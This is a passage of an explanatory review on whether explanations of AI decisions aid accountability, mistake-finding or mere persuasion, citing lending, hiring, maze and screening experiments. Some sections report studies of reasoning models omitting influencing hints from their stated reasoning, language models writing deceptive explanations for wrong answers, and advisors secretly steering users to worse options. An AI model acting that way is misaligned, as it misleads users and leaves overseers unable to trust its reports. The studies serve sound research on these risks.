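Even a legal right to an explanation may achieve little if the organisation that made the decision can choose which explanation to give. Bordt and colleagues argue that this freedom to choose makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for holding organisations to account. Their argument covers explanations of single decisions by models that use tabular data, such as loan applications.

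Bordt and colleagues distinguish *cooperative* from *adversarial* contexts by the incentives of the two sides. A company that makes a tool for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to use it well, so the context is cooperative and both sides benefit from the most informative explanation. A bank and an applicant it has refused are in an adversarial context, because the applicant may use the explanation to contest the refusal. The bank therefore has an interest in giving an explanation that is hard to contest. It might worry about losing the applicant's trust in a long relationship, but this matters less if the two never deal with each other again.

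The bank has no uniquely correct explanation to give. A model is limited to the information in its data, so if a patient's illness was due to smoking but the data include age and not smoking, an explanation may point to age. Even within the data, a complex model has no single "true reason" for its output. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual methods each measure something different, and Bordt and colleagues see no objective ground for calling one of them correct.

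The bank can therefore influence the explanation through several choices that are all defensible:

- **The method.** For one person in a US income dataset, SHAP gave a large role to age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the largest to capital gains. In the German credit data, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant.
- **The model.** On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when the predictions matched. For a typical applicant in the German data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another.
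- **The reference group.** SHAP needs other cases for comparison. In a simple artificial example, comparing a person only with members of their own group, instead of with everyone, moved almost all the weight from one feature to another.

The bank would not have to falsify anything. It could try several reasonable settings and keep the one whose explanations caused the least trouble.

Finally, Bordt and colleagues argue that checking the explanations does not solve the problem. An outside examiner can check whether they match the model only by running cases through it. But an examiner who can do that can also test the model directly for discrimination, using data they choose, and doesn't need the bank's explanations. With access to the code and training data, the examiner could tell whether the bank had used its explanation method properly, but not whether it should have chosen that method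 or that model. In the worst case, they say, the explanations lead people to believe that an unjustified decision was objective.

The argument gives good reason not to accept a post-hoc explanation as proof that a decision was justified, but it is less convincing as a case against giving applicants explanations at all. The experiments show how much freedom a bank would have in choosing an explanation, but not that banks exploit it. Explanations can also reveal mistakes that an examiner would miss. If a clerk has mistyped the length of a loan, the model may be working perfectly, and only the applicant knows that the file is wrong. The bank could still leave out the length of the loan by choosing one of the other hundred counterfactuals, but not if it also had to show the applicant all the data it had used.

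The Court's ruling leaves part of this problem open. The Court accepts that it may be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result, but a bank with a hundred true counterfactuals still has to choose among them. Regulators could reduce that freedom by prescribing the method and the reference group in advance, but the bank would still choose the model.

One alternative is an *interpretable model*, which is simple enough for people to follow its calculation. For example, a bank might subtract a fixed number of points for each extra year of a loan and refuse anyone below a published total. Its explanation would then be the actual calculation, not an approximation. Bordt and colleagues expected that much of their criticism would not apply to such models, but knew of no research testing them in adversarial settings. A bank might also choose between two equally accurate points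 systems that refuse the same applicant for different reasons.

Bordt and colleagues put more hope in independent audits. An auditor can compare thousands of decisions and find, for example, that the bank refuses women more often than men with similar finances. No explanation of a single refusal could show this. But audits need skilled staff and a lot of time, and the researchers say it is not yet clear which legal requirements an auditor can check. An audit that finds no discrimination also does not tell an applicant why the bank refused them.

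### When a language model gives its own reasons

A language model can generate reasons for an answer it gave, but these reasons are also model output and may leave out what influenced the answer. A separate explanation method may therefore still be necessary.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful account of its reasoning would have included the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The accounts that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity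 doesn't explain the omissions.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found much lower rates with a different test in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models tended to answer "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini showed this kind of pattern on 13% of the pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed it on 0.04% when it reasoned at length.

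These results are compatible because the studies counted different things. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which they had planted an influence and the model had followed it. Arcuschin and colleagues tested ordinary questions, and their method detects a hidden influence only if it makes the model contradict itself. A recruitment model that slightly favoured younger applicants could pass Arcuschin and colleagues' test even if its explanations never mentioned age. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

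Language models can do better when they report on another system. Given the SHAP scores, the best model in Van den Bulck and colleagues' test almost always stated correctly whether a factor helped or hurt the person. This task is easier, and the narratives could be no more faithful than the scores. Still, the finding suggests a practical arrangement in which an interpretable model makes the decision and a language model only puts the result into words.

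For some decisions, it may matter little what drove the language model. If the law denies a benefit to anyone above a certain income, and the claimant's income is above it, the refusal is justified however the model arrived at it. Anyone can check the income and the rule. In most hiring decisions, though, almost every applicant has some weakness that could support a rejection, so a true and relevant reason may hide that the applicant's age decided the matter. A convincing rejection letter can't rule this out, but an employer or auditor can test for it by changing the age on the application and running the model again several times.

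### Who answers for the reasons

Even if an AI system gave reasons that were true, relevant and faithful, it could not answer for them as a person can. A loan officer who refuses an application can listen to the applicant, admit a mistake and change the decision, and may face consequences for treating people unfairly. A language model can respond to follow-up questions, but it faces no consequences if its reasons are bad, and it may have no authority to change the decision.

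The usual reply is that the institution, not the machine, should justify the decision. EU law takes this approach. The GDPR places its duties on the organisation that decides how to use the data, and Article 86 of the AI Act places its duties on the organisation that uses the AI system.

Some of the reasons for a decision come from the institution. In the German credit example, SHAP scores could explain why the model gave an applicant a risk of 30%, but not why the threshold for refusal was 25%. A real bank would set that threshold by deciding how many good customers it was willing to turn away to avoid a bad loan. It would also decide which data to use and whether to allow exceptions. A person at the bank can defend or change those choices.

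Naming a responsible person is not enough if that person knows only the system's output and explanation. A loan officer who reads out a list of SHAP scores adds nothing to the explanation. Participants in a study by Woodruff and colleagues wanted humans to oversee AI systems and step in when the systems might be wrong, but the researchers caution that dividing this work well between people and machines is difficult. Gabriel Lima and colleagues argue that explanations can help developers of AI systems shift responsibility onto others. To justify a refusal on the bank's behalf, an employee would need to see the original application as well as the system's explanation, know why the bank treats each factor as relevant, and have the power to approve the loan.

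## Do explanations help people find the AI's mistakes?

According to the fault-revealing account, an explanation can help people decide whether to accept an AI's answer mainly by exposing mistakes, as when the loan applicant spots the mistyped 48 months.

Many researchers expected that people would routinely notice when an explanation made no sense, become suspicious and reject the answer. The small average effects in the meta-analyses suggest that this seldom happens. According to the best-developed theory, it happens only when readers can check the answer with less effort than it would take to work it out themselves.

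### Checking an answer without working it out

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify whether the AI's answer is correct. The claim covers situations where a person receives an AI's recommendation on a single case and makes the final decision.

Their main example is a maze. The question is whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and the AI answers yes. Without an explanation, a person can trust the answer, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. If the line reaches the exit without crossing one, the answer is right. If it crosses a wall, the answer could still be right because another path may exist, so the person needs to solve the maze themselves.

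Someone who can check answers like this benefits even from a poor AI. Fok and Weld imagine a person who sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 80% of the time. The AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always reveal whether it is right. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and sorts the other images alone, so their expected accuracy is:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

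A person who is right 50% of the time when working alone would reach 55%. The calculation assumes that people do equally well on the images the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. If the AI succeeded only on easy images that the person would have sorted correctly anyway, the person would gain nothing.

Fok and Weld compare these explanations with the certificates that computer scientists use for NP-complete problems. These are yes/no problems where a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a quick way to find one. An example is whether you can colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. A network of 50 points has 3⁵⁰ possible colourings, or about 700 billion trillion. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but the time every known method needs can still grow exponentially with the size of the network. To check a finished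 colouring, which serves as the certificate, you only have to look at each connection once. Mazes are much easier for a computer to solve, but for a person there is a similar gap between solving and checking.

Whether an explanation lets the reader check the AI's answer depends on the question as well as the type of explanation. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can check the answer from that sentence alone. If the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the opening praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read to the end, where the reviewer calls the film terrible. A path drawn through a maze lets the reader check that it leads to an exit, but to check which of three exits is nearest, the reader would need to see the shortest path to each.

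Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness less important for a single decision. A path through a maze is useful even if the AI found the exit in some other way. A printout of all the weights in a large linear model would be completely faithful, but nobody could use it to check an answer. Faithfulness matters more for justification, because a reason that played no part in a decision is only a pretext.

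### Studies with and without a way to check

The theory responds to a puzzle in earlier research. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), including Fok and Weld, noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that studies in which explanations improved decisions had generally used an AI more accurate than the people it advised. In those studies, as with the fake hotel reviews, people would have done better by accepting all the AI's answers.

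Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 people and an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, an admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone with AI help saw its answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or sentences for the reviews and a short argument that a researcher had written or adapted from a textbook for the LSAT questions.

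On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, which was also better than the AI alone. When the AI highlighted words as well, they scored 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either. When the AI was wrong about a beer review or an LSAT question, people did worse if they saw the case for its answer. On the book reviews they did five points better if they saw it, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes for themselves. The researchers also presented the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

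Fok and Weld attribute results like these to explanations that don't let people check the AI's answer. For example, the highlighted words in a review show what influenced the AI but not whether the review as a whole is positive. Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies to support this view.

| Tasks | Results | Did the explanation let people check the answer? | Did people and AI together beat both? |
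|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending, income or apartment prices, spotting fake reviews, and others | 21 | No | No |
| Judging reviews, answering LSAT questions, classifying images | 3 | No | Yes, but also without explanations |
| Mazes, trivia, questions answered from Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions | 5 | Yes | Yes |

The pattern is perfect, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were already public. In two of the studies, people answered questions about long texts. Fok and Weld counted the one with interactive explanations as checkable and the other as not, which may be correct but also fits the results. The trivia study is a doubtful success, since Bansal and colleagues had earlier listed it among the studies in which people and AI together did not beat the AI alone. The table illustrates the theory more than it tests it.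 A proper test would vary how easy an answer is to check while keeping the task the same.

### When people bother to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran experiments of this kind. They argue that overreliance is not an unavoidable bias. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and they often decide that it isn't worth it. The researchers put this in words, but a simple version is that people check when:

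chance that the AI is wrong × value of catching the mistake > effort of checking

If the AI is wrong one time in five, checking its answer is worth up to 10 cents of effort when a correct answer earns 50 cents, but only up to a fifth of a cent when a correct answer earns one cent. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort.

In the experiments, people recruited online had to choose which of four possible exits from a maze they could reach from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit. It was normally right in 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Easy mazes were 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50.

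| What the researchers compared | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path and no explanation | 340 | Less overreliance with the path in hard mazes, no clear difference in easy or medium ones |
| Highlighted path and the same path in words | 340, half of them from the first study | Less overreliance with the highlighted path in medium and hard mazes |
| A path that turned blue after crossing a wall, and the other versions | 286, of whom 15 saw the blue path | No overreliance at all with the blue path |
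| Bonuses of 50 cents and one cent per correct answer | 114 | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |

A written path such as "left, up, right, up" contains the same information as a highlighted line, but the reader has to trace it through the maze step by step. People who saw the written path followed wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation. An explanation can therefore contain everything needed to find a mistake and still not help people find it. The result also suggests that having an explanation did not by itself make these participants more trusting.

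In a fifth study, 76 people chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits. They were willing to give up about 19 more credits for an explanation that highlighted the path than for a written one.

Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that the highlighted path would reduce overreliance in medium mazes too, but it did not. They suggest that Bansal and colleagues found no benefit because judging reviews was too easy for explanations to save much effort, while the arguments about LSAT questions were too hard to check. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known.

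The mazes were also an unusually favourable case. The highlighted path was a complete solution, and every mistake appeared in it as a line through a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that users can't necessarily tell from methods such as SHAP whether a prediction is true. The stakes were low, and some participants enjoyed the puzzles, which may have made them more willing to check.

In fact-checking, which is closer to everyday use, people also check an answer if they have something to check it against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, describes an experiment in which participants could open two passages of evidence for each claim that an AI had assessed. Of these participants, 64% opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. Explanations did not increase overreliance, and participants' comments suggest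 that they often used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

### Why feature attributions rarely allow a check

Suppose an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and a feature attribution lists the defendant's age and four previous arrests as the main factors. A judge can confirm both facts in the file, but neither shows whether this person will commit another crime. The same problem arises in the many experiments that ask people to guess from someone's age, education and job whether that person earns more than a certain amount. An attribution shows how the model used those facts, but not what the person actually earns.

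Chance also affects many of these outcomes. Fok and Weld point out that two borrowers can submit identical loan applications, and one may repay while the other defaults. No explanation based on the applications could help a lender know to accept the AI's prediction in one case and reject it in the other. If the lender treats both predictions the same way, measures such as discernment still count one of the decisions as a mistake. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to ask whether people relied on the AI when it was more likely than they were to be right.

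Since readers cannot check the prediction, they tend to compare the listed factors with their own expectations. If the two match, readers may become more confident in a wrong answer. If they don't, readers may find it easier to explain away the difference than to reconsider the answer.

An attribution can still help people notice a wrong input, such as a mistyped loan length, if they know the correct figure. It can also reveal that a model is badly wrong. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

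But this kind of warning is unreliable. An AI can make a mistake for a sensible reason, as with the film review that began with praise. It can also reach the right answer for a bad reason. If the patient has cancer but the system relied on a meaningless mark, the explanation could lead the doctor to reject a correct diagnosis. A more careful doctor would read the scan from scratch, but then the explanation would save no time.

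### Inaccurate scores for job applicants

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) tested attributions in a case where careful readers could have found the mistakes. In the experiment, 218 people rated how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. The scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three.

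Half the participants also saw a bar graph showing how five features, such as work experience and English skills, raised or lowered the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. One applicant spoke fluent English and had an above-average final grade, but the graph showed both as lowering the score. The researchers expected people to compare the graph with the CV and realise that something was wrong.

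Participants noticed the inaccurate scores to some extent. Their own ratings differed from the accurate scores by about 15 points on average and from the inaccurate ones by about 27. However, people who saw the graphs stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who did not, while the graphs made little difference when the scores were accurate. The graphs therefore made people slightly worse at telling accurate scores from inaccurate ones. They also made people feel they understood the algorithm better, with an average of 3.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.58 without graphs.

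Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that an explanation may convince people whatever it contains. Another possible reason is that the graphs saved too little effort to encourage people to check, since comparing five bars with a CV takes about as much work as assessing the CV.

The effect was small, and it came from an exploratory analysis after the main prediction about explanations had failed. The study based each applicant's "true" suitability on ratings by six graduate students, because a CV has no objectively correct score. All the errors were scores that were too low, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice an unsuitable applicant whose score was too high.

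### A proof that computers can check

Mathematics provides an extreme example of an answer that people can verify without following its reasoning. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version would be about 60,000 pages long and that Alpöge did not release one.

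The people who maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code and that several independent programs had checked the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of these programs took less than 28 minutes.

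People still had to check that the code proved the right theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the formal statement in Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that the proof matched it. This step matters because code can prove a different theorem from the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean for mathematics, discusses 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code the month before. In around 38 cases, the code did not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, although OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claimed to settle a question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only a corollary from the paper.

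The checks give mathematicians good reason to accept the Riemann hypothesis, but Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that they do not explain the proof. This fits Fok and Weld's view that readers can judge an answer without understanding how the AI reached it. The Lean and Mathlib communities still look forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas, which shows that people may want an explanation for reasons other than deciding whether the answer is right.

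### Decisions without a quick check

The most obvious objection to the fault-revealing account is that it applies to very few of the decisions people worry about. Lending, hiring and sentencing have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Nobody can write a formal definition of a fair criminal sentence, for example, and have a computer confirm that a judge's sentence meets it.

Fok and Weld largely agree. They draw on research by the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and colleagues, which found that a group could solve a mathematical puzzle if just one member had the right answer and could demonstrate it to the others. Matters of judgement have no demonstrable answer, and Fok and Weld include loan applications and predictions of reoffending among these. If they are right, better explanation methods will do little to help people catch wrong predictions of this kind.

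People may still be able to check parts of these decisions. A loan officer cannot verify that an applicant will default, but can verify the income on the form and whether the bank applied its own rules. Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree and expect even a line showing 90% of the way through a maze to save enough effort to be useful. How much a partial check helps in lending depends on how many mistakes come from bad data rather than uncertainty about the future.

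Checking can be difficult even when all the evidence is available. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared aids for verifying AI answers, including a PDF of the source document and an explanation written by a language model. With the explanation, people accepted more answers and were worse at detecting errors. They also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, though they did not trust the explanation more than the other aids. When an answer was a list or a summary, they were somewhat less accurate with the explanation than with the PDF. To check a summary, a reader has to confirm each point and make sure nothing important is missing, which may mean reading the whole document.

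### As mistakes become rarer

Better AI may also make the remaining mistakes harder to find, because people who rarely find a mistake have less reason to keep looking. If a correct answer is worth 50 cents, checking the AI's answer is worth at most 10 cents on average when the AI is wrong one time in five, but only half a cent when it is wrong one time in a hundred.

The mistakes may also become less obvious. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well readers could judge whether a language model's answer was right after reading its justification. They split the answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether readers had judged it correctly without the justification. The score is the average accuracy across the four groups, equally weighted, so a reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5 even if the model is right 90% of the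 time.

Most of the readers were language models, because the researchers needed far more judgements than they could collect from people. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to have the lowest scores, mainly because readers had more trouble recognising those models' wrong answers. After one small model was trained on preferred responses, readers who saw its justifications for school arithmetic problems caught 60% of the errors they had missed without them, down from 72% before the training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training made the text more fluent and removed clues that something was wrong. Strong models may also score badly because they fail mostly on hard questions, where any reader would struggle.

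The researchers also tested 19 students on competition mathematics. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, so it isn't good evidence that justifications do harm, but they clearly didn't help much. Rewording the justifications or adding expressions of confidence did not consistently help the language-model readers either. Those readers did better when the justification included new information, such as the results of an outside fact-check, which supports the idea that readers need something to check an answer against.

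If an AI is far more accurate than its readers, they may be right to stop looking for mistakes. Fok and Weld describe a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. They think the person should defer to the AI when unsure, even though this will occasionally mean accepting an error. However, few systems are that accurate on the cases that matter most.

### Explanations for developers and auditors

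Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions, and they think explanations of how a model works may be better suited to debugging and audits.

A doctor needs to know whether a particular patient has lung cancer. A highlighted mark outside the lung does not settle that, and it can mislead the doctor when the model's diagnosis is correct. A developer, however, needs to know whether the model will work in other hospitals. If the model highlights the same kind of mark in scan after scan, it may have learned to recognise something about the hospital's equipment, which should concern the developer even if every diagnosis so far has been correct.

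Faithfulness matters much more here, since an explanation that misdescribes the model could lead the developer to look for a fault that does not exist. Bordt and colleagues' objection also applies to outside audits, because an auditor who can run the model can test it directly. But no one can run every possible test, and an explanation can suggest where to start. In the lung example, the developer could remove the mark from the scans and see whether the diagnoses change.

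## Do explanations persuade people even when the AI is wrong?

According to the persuasion account, explanations mainly make people more willing to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it is right. A loan officer who cannot check a prediction may still find the explanation for it convincing.

Researchers can test this account by measuring discernment, which rises if an explanation improves people's judgement. If the explanation only persuades, people follow more of both the AI's right answers and its wrong ones, by about the same amount.

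The test works only if the AI is wrong often enough. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that when an AI is almost always right, people who trust every answer make few mistakes, so every kind of explanation seems to work. If the AI is right 90% of the time, someone who judges 20 cases sees only about two wrong answers. Participants should also know enough to follow the explanation but too little to work out the answer without it.

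The effect of an explanation on discernment also depends on how often people follow the AI without one. Suppose they already follow 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. An explanation can raise the first figure by at most 5 points, but it can raise the second by as much as 40. Discernment may then fall because there was more room for people to accept wrong answers.

AI advice can also mislead people when it comes without an explanation. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who were asked difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet their confidence nearly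 doubled. Unless a study includes a group that sees the AI's advice without an explanation, researchers could wrongly attribute this harm to explanations.

### Two routes to persuasion

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) draws on the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory from the 1980s. In this model, people can be persuaded by weighing the content of a message (the *central route*) or by responding to cues such as fluent writing, precise numbers or a confident tone (the *peripheral route*).

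A loan officer on the central route would ask whether 48 months is really a long time to repay this particular loan. One on the peripheral route would notice that the explanation is well written and gives the risk as exactly 70%. Both might accept the refusal, but only the officer who weighed the reasons would be likely to notice if they were bad.

Weighing every explanation takes effort, and *To Trust or to Think* (2021) argues that people make most decisions using mental shortcuts. This would explain why adding explanations has not stopped people from following an AI's wrong advice.

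Several studies suggest that cues alone can persuade people. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) describes research by Eiband and colleagues in which "placebic" explanations, which contained no information, affected trust about as much as real ones. It also describes a study in which people trusted an AI more when they saw a statement of its accuracy, even if the stated accuracy was only 50%. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* found that people were more likely to accept recommendations that came with high confidence, including wrong ones. Relying on a confidence score can still be reasonable if the AI is right more often when the score is high.

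Explanations can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ruth Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer visual puzzles in three steps. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation. The explanation always came last, so some of the extra confidence may have come from looking at the same puzzle a third time.

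A placebo text can help separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having something to read. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used one with language models in place of human readers. Explanations made the models more confident, but only because text was present, whatever it said. In another task, accuracy fell from 30% to 15% when the models read an explanation. People may react differently, so these results are only a reason to run the same test on people.

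### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a large field experiment that tested explanations on people doing real work. It was run with MIT Solve, a platform for social entrepreneurs that holds annual competitions with up to $1 million in funding. The 228 participants, 72 experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 volunteers from its wider community, screened 48 proposals for improving access to health care. They made 3,002 decisions about whether a proposal was good enough to go on to the next round.

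The experiment had three conditions. Screeners worked without AI, with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of these conditions and judged the screeners' decisions against those of an independent panel of experts.

Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in the latest version of the study, recommendations improved the screeners' decisions only when they came without a rationale, although screeners followed them more when they included one. The difference mattered most when GPT-4 recommended rejection. Screeners who read a rationale were particularly likely to follow that recommendation, and they rejected substantially more proposals that the panel would have advanced. The researchers say that the rationales reduced "productive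 overrides", in which a screener correctly rejects the AI's advice.

*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post from the technology consultancy Okoone, reports that screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's recommendations 54% of the time overall without AI, which is close to chance. With AI, the rate was about 75%, with or without a rationale. Most of the rise in agreement therefore came from the recommendation itself, and the rationales mainly changed which recommendations people followed.

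To explain why a rationale has more effect on rejections, the researchers suggest that people give more weight to negative information, and that a rejection is easier to justify under uncertainty because it commits no money. A fluent list of weaknesses gives the screener reasons to choose the option that already feels safer.

Both versions of the paper found that rationales made people more compliant without making their decisions better than a bare recommendation did. It is less certain whether a recommendation with a rationale is better than no AI, because the versions differ on this. The 2025 conference paper reported that both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, but in the 2026 version only the bare recommendations improved decisions.

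*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, the first account by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, focused on when people followed GPT-4's advice. When GPT-4 failed a proposal on an objective criterion (one that depends on measurable facts), seeing a rationale made no significant difference. When it failed a proposal on a subjective criterion, people followed the advice 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. The effect was similar for experts and non-experts. Fok and Weld's theory of verification predicts this difference between objective and subjective criteria, because a screener can look up a fact in the application but can't look up whether an idea is original.

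On the objective criteria, screeners who clicked more while viewing an AI recommendation to fail a proposal were more likely to override it, especially if they saw a rationale. They may have found mistakes by looking more closely, or looked more closely because they already had doubts.

In this experiment, a "wrong" recommendation is one that the expert panel disagreed with. The panel had only four experts, and another panel might have chosen different proposals. An unusual proposal might also succeed even if every expert dismissed it.

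### Making the explanations more persuasive

If explanations work by persuading, more persuasive ones should have a larger effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people recruited online. Half guessed from census records whether a person earned more than a certain amount. The other half guessed whether a secondary school student had passed a class, based on details such as study time and absences.

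Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% to 75% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. Three others also read an explanation, which was neutral for one group, persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third. The text appeared word by word, and people could answer only once it was complete, which made the text harder to skip. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

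The results did not support either of the researchers' preregistered predictions, which were that people would follow the AI more and make worse decisions as the explanations became more persuasive. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, and people relied on the AI most when the explanation was neutral.

| What people saw | Reliance compared with the prediction alone | People who were more accurate than the AI |
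|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | – | 30.0% |
| Neutral explanation | Significantly higher | 31.2% |
| Persuasive explanation | Higher, but not quite significant | 22.5% |
| Extremely persuasive explanation | No significant increase | 23.8% |

Reliance tapered off with the extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because exaggerated and manipulative language put readers off. People also took longer to decide after reading them. The differences in the last column could be due to chance.

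To find out why accuracy stayed the same even though people followed a mostly accurate AI more often, the researchers split the cases by whether the AI was right. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. The persuasion account predicts this pattern, but the analysis was exploratory, so another experiment needs to confirm the result.

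Overall accuracy can hide this pattern. In the invented 100-case example, the AI is right 70% of the time. If people follow five percentage points more of both its right and its wrong answers, they make a net gain of only two correct decisions.

The explanations in this experiment also had little chance to help in any other way, since readers could not check predictions of this kind.

### Explanations written to mislead

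The explanations in these experiments supported whatever the AI had predicted and were not meant to deceive. But someone who wanted to mislead people could choose a wrong answer and ask a language model to defend it. According to *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), language models can do this well enough to make wrong answers look correct to people and to other language models. The study's human raters often disagreed with one another, so the size of the effect on people is uncertain.

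Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2025) in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Deceptive explanations could also be more persuasive than no explanation. This may be because a writer who can invent or omit facts can make a tidier argument than one who has to deal with the real evidence.

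Fan and colleagues treat such explanations as a security threat. In the attack they describe, the attacker changes only the AI's explanation, so that people keep trusting a wrong answer. In a test with more than 200 people, participants reported almost the same trust in wrong answers with misleading explanations as in right answers with ordinary ones. Most said they based their trust on the explanation rather than on the facts or the AI system.

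Misleading explanations were most persuasive when they resembled expert writing. People were most vulnerable to them on harder tasks and in fact-based subjects such as medicine and business, and less vulnerable in mathematics and law. A reader may be able to spot a bad step in a mathematical argument, but someone who doesn't already know the answer to a medical question may not be able to tell a false claim about a drug from a true one.

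People's trust in each answer depended mainly on its explanation and little on earlier tasks. Repeatedly catching bad explanations reduced trust over time, but a run of good ones restored it. Noticing one deceptive explanation may therefore do little to protect people from the next one.

This study mainly measured trust, whereas a randomised experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues measured changes in preferences. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how 233 people rated four options in a financial or emotional decision, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a friend. They then consulted an AI advisor and rated the options again. Some advisors were neutral, and others had hidden instructions to steer people towards a worse option.

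The misaligned advisors multiplied participants' odds of preferring a worse option by about five to eight. The share who preferred one rose by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Yet between 76% and 87% of participants called these advisors helpful. The experiment tested whole conversations, including the advice itself, so it cannot show how much of the change came from the reasons the advisors gave.

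### Effects on later decisions

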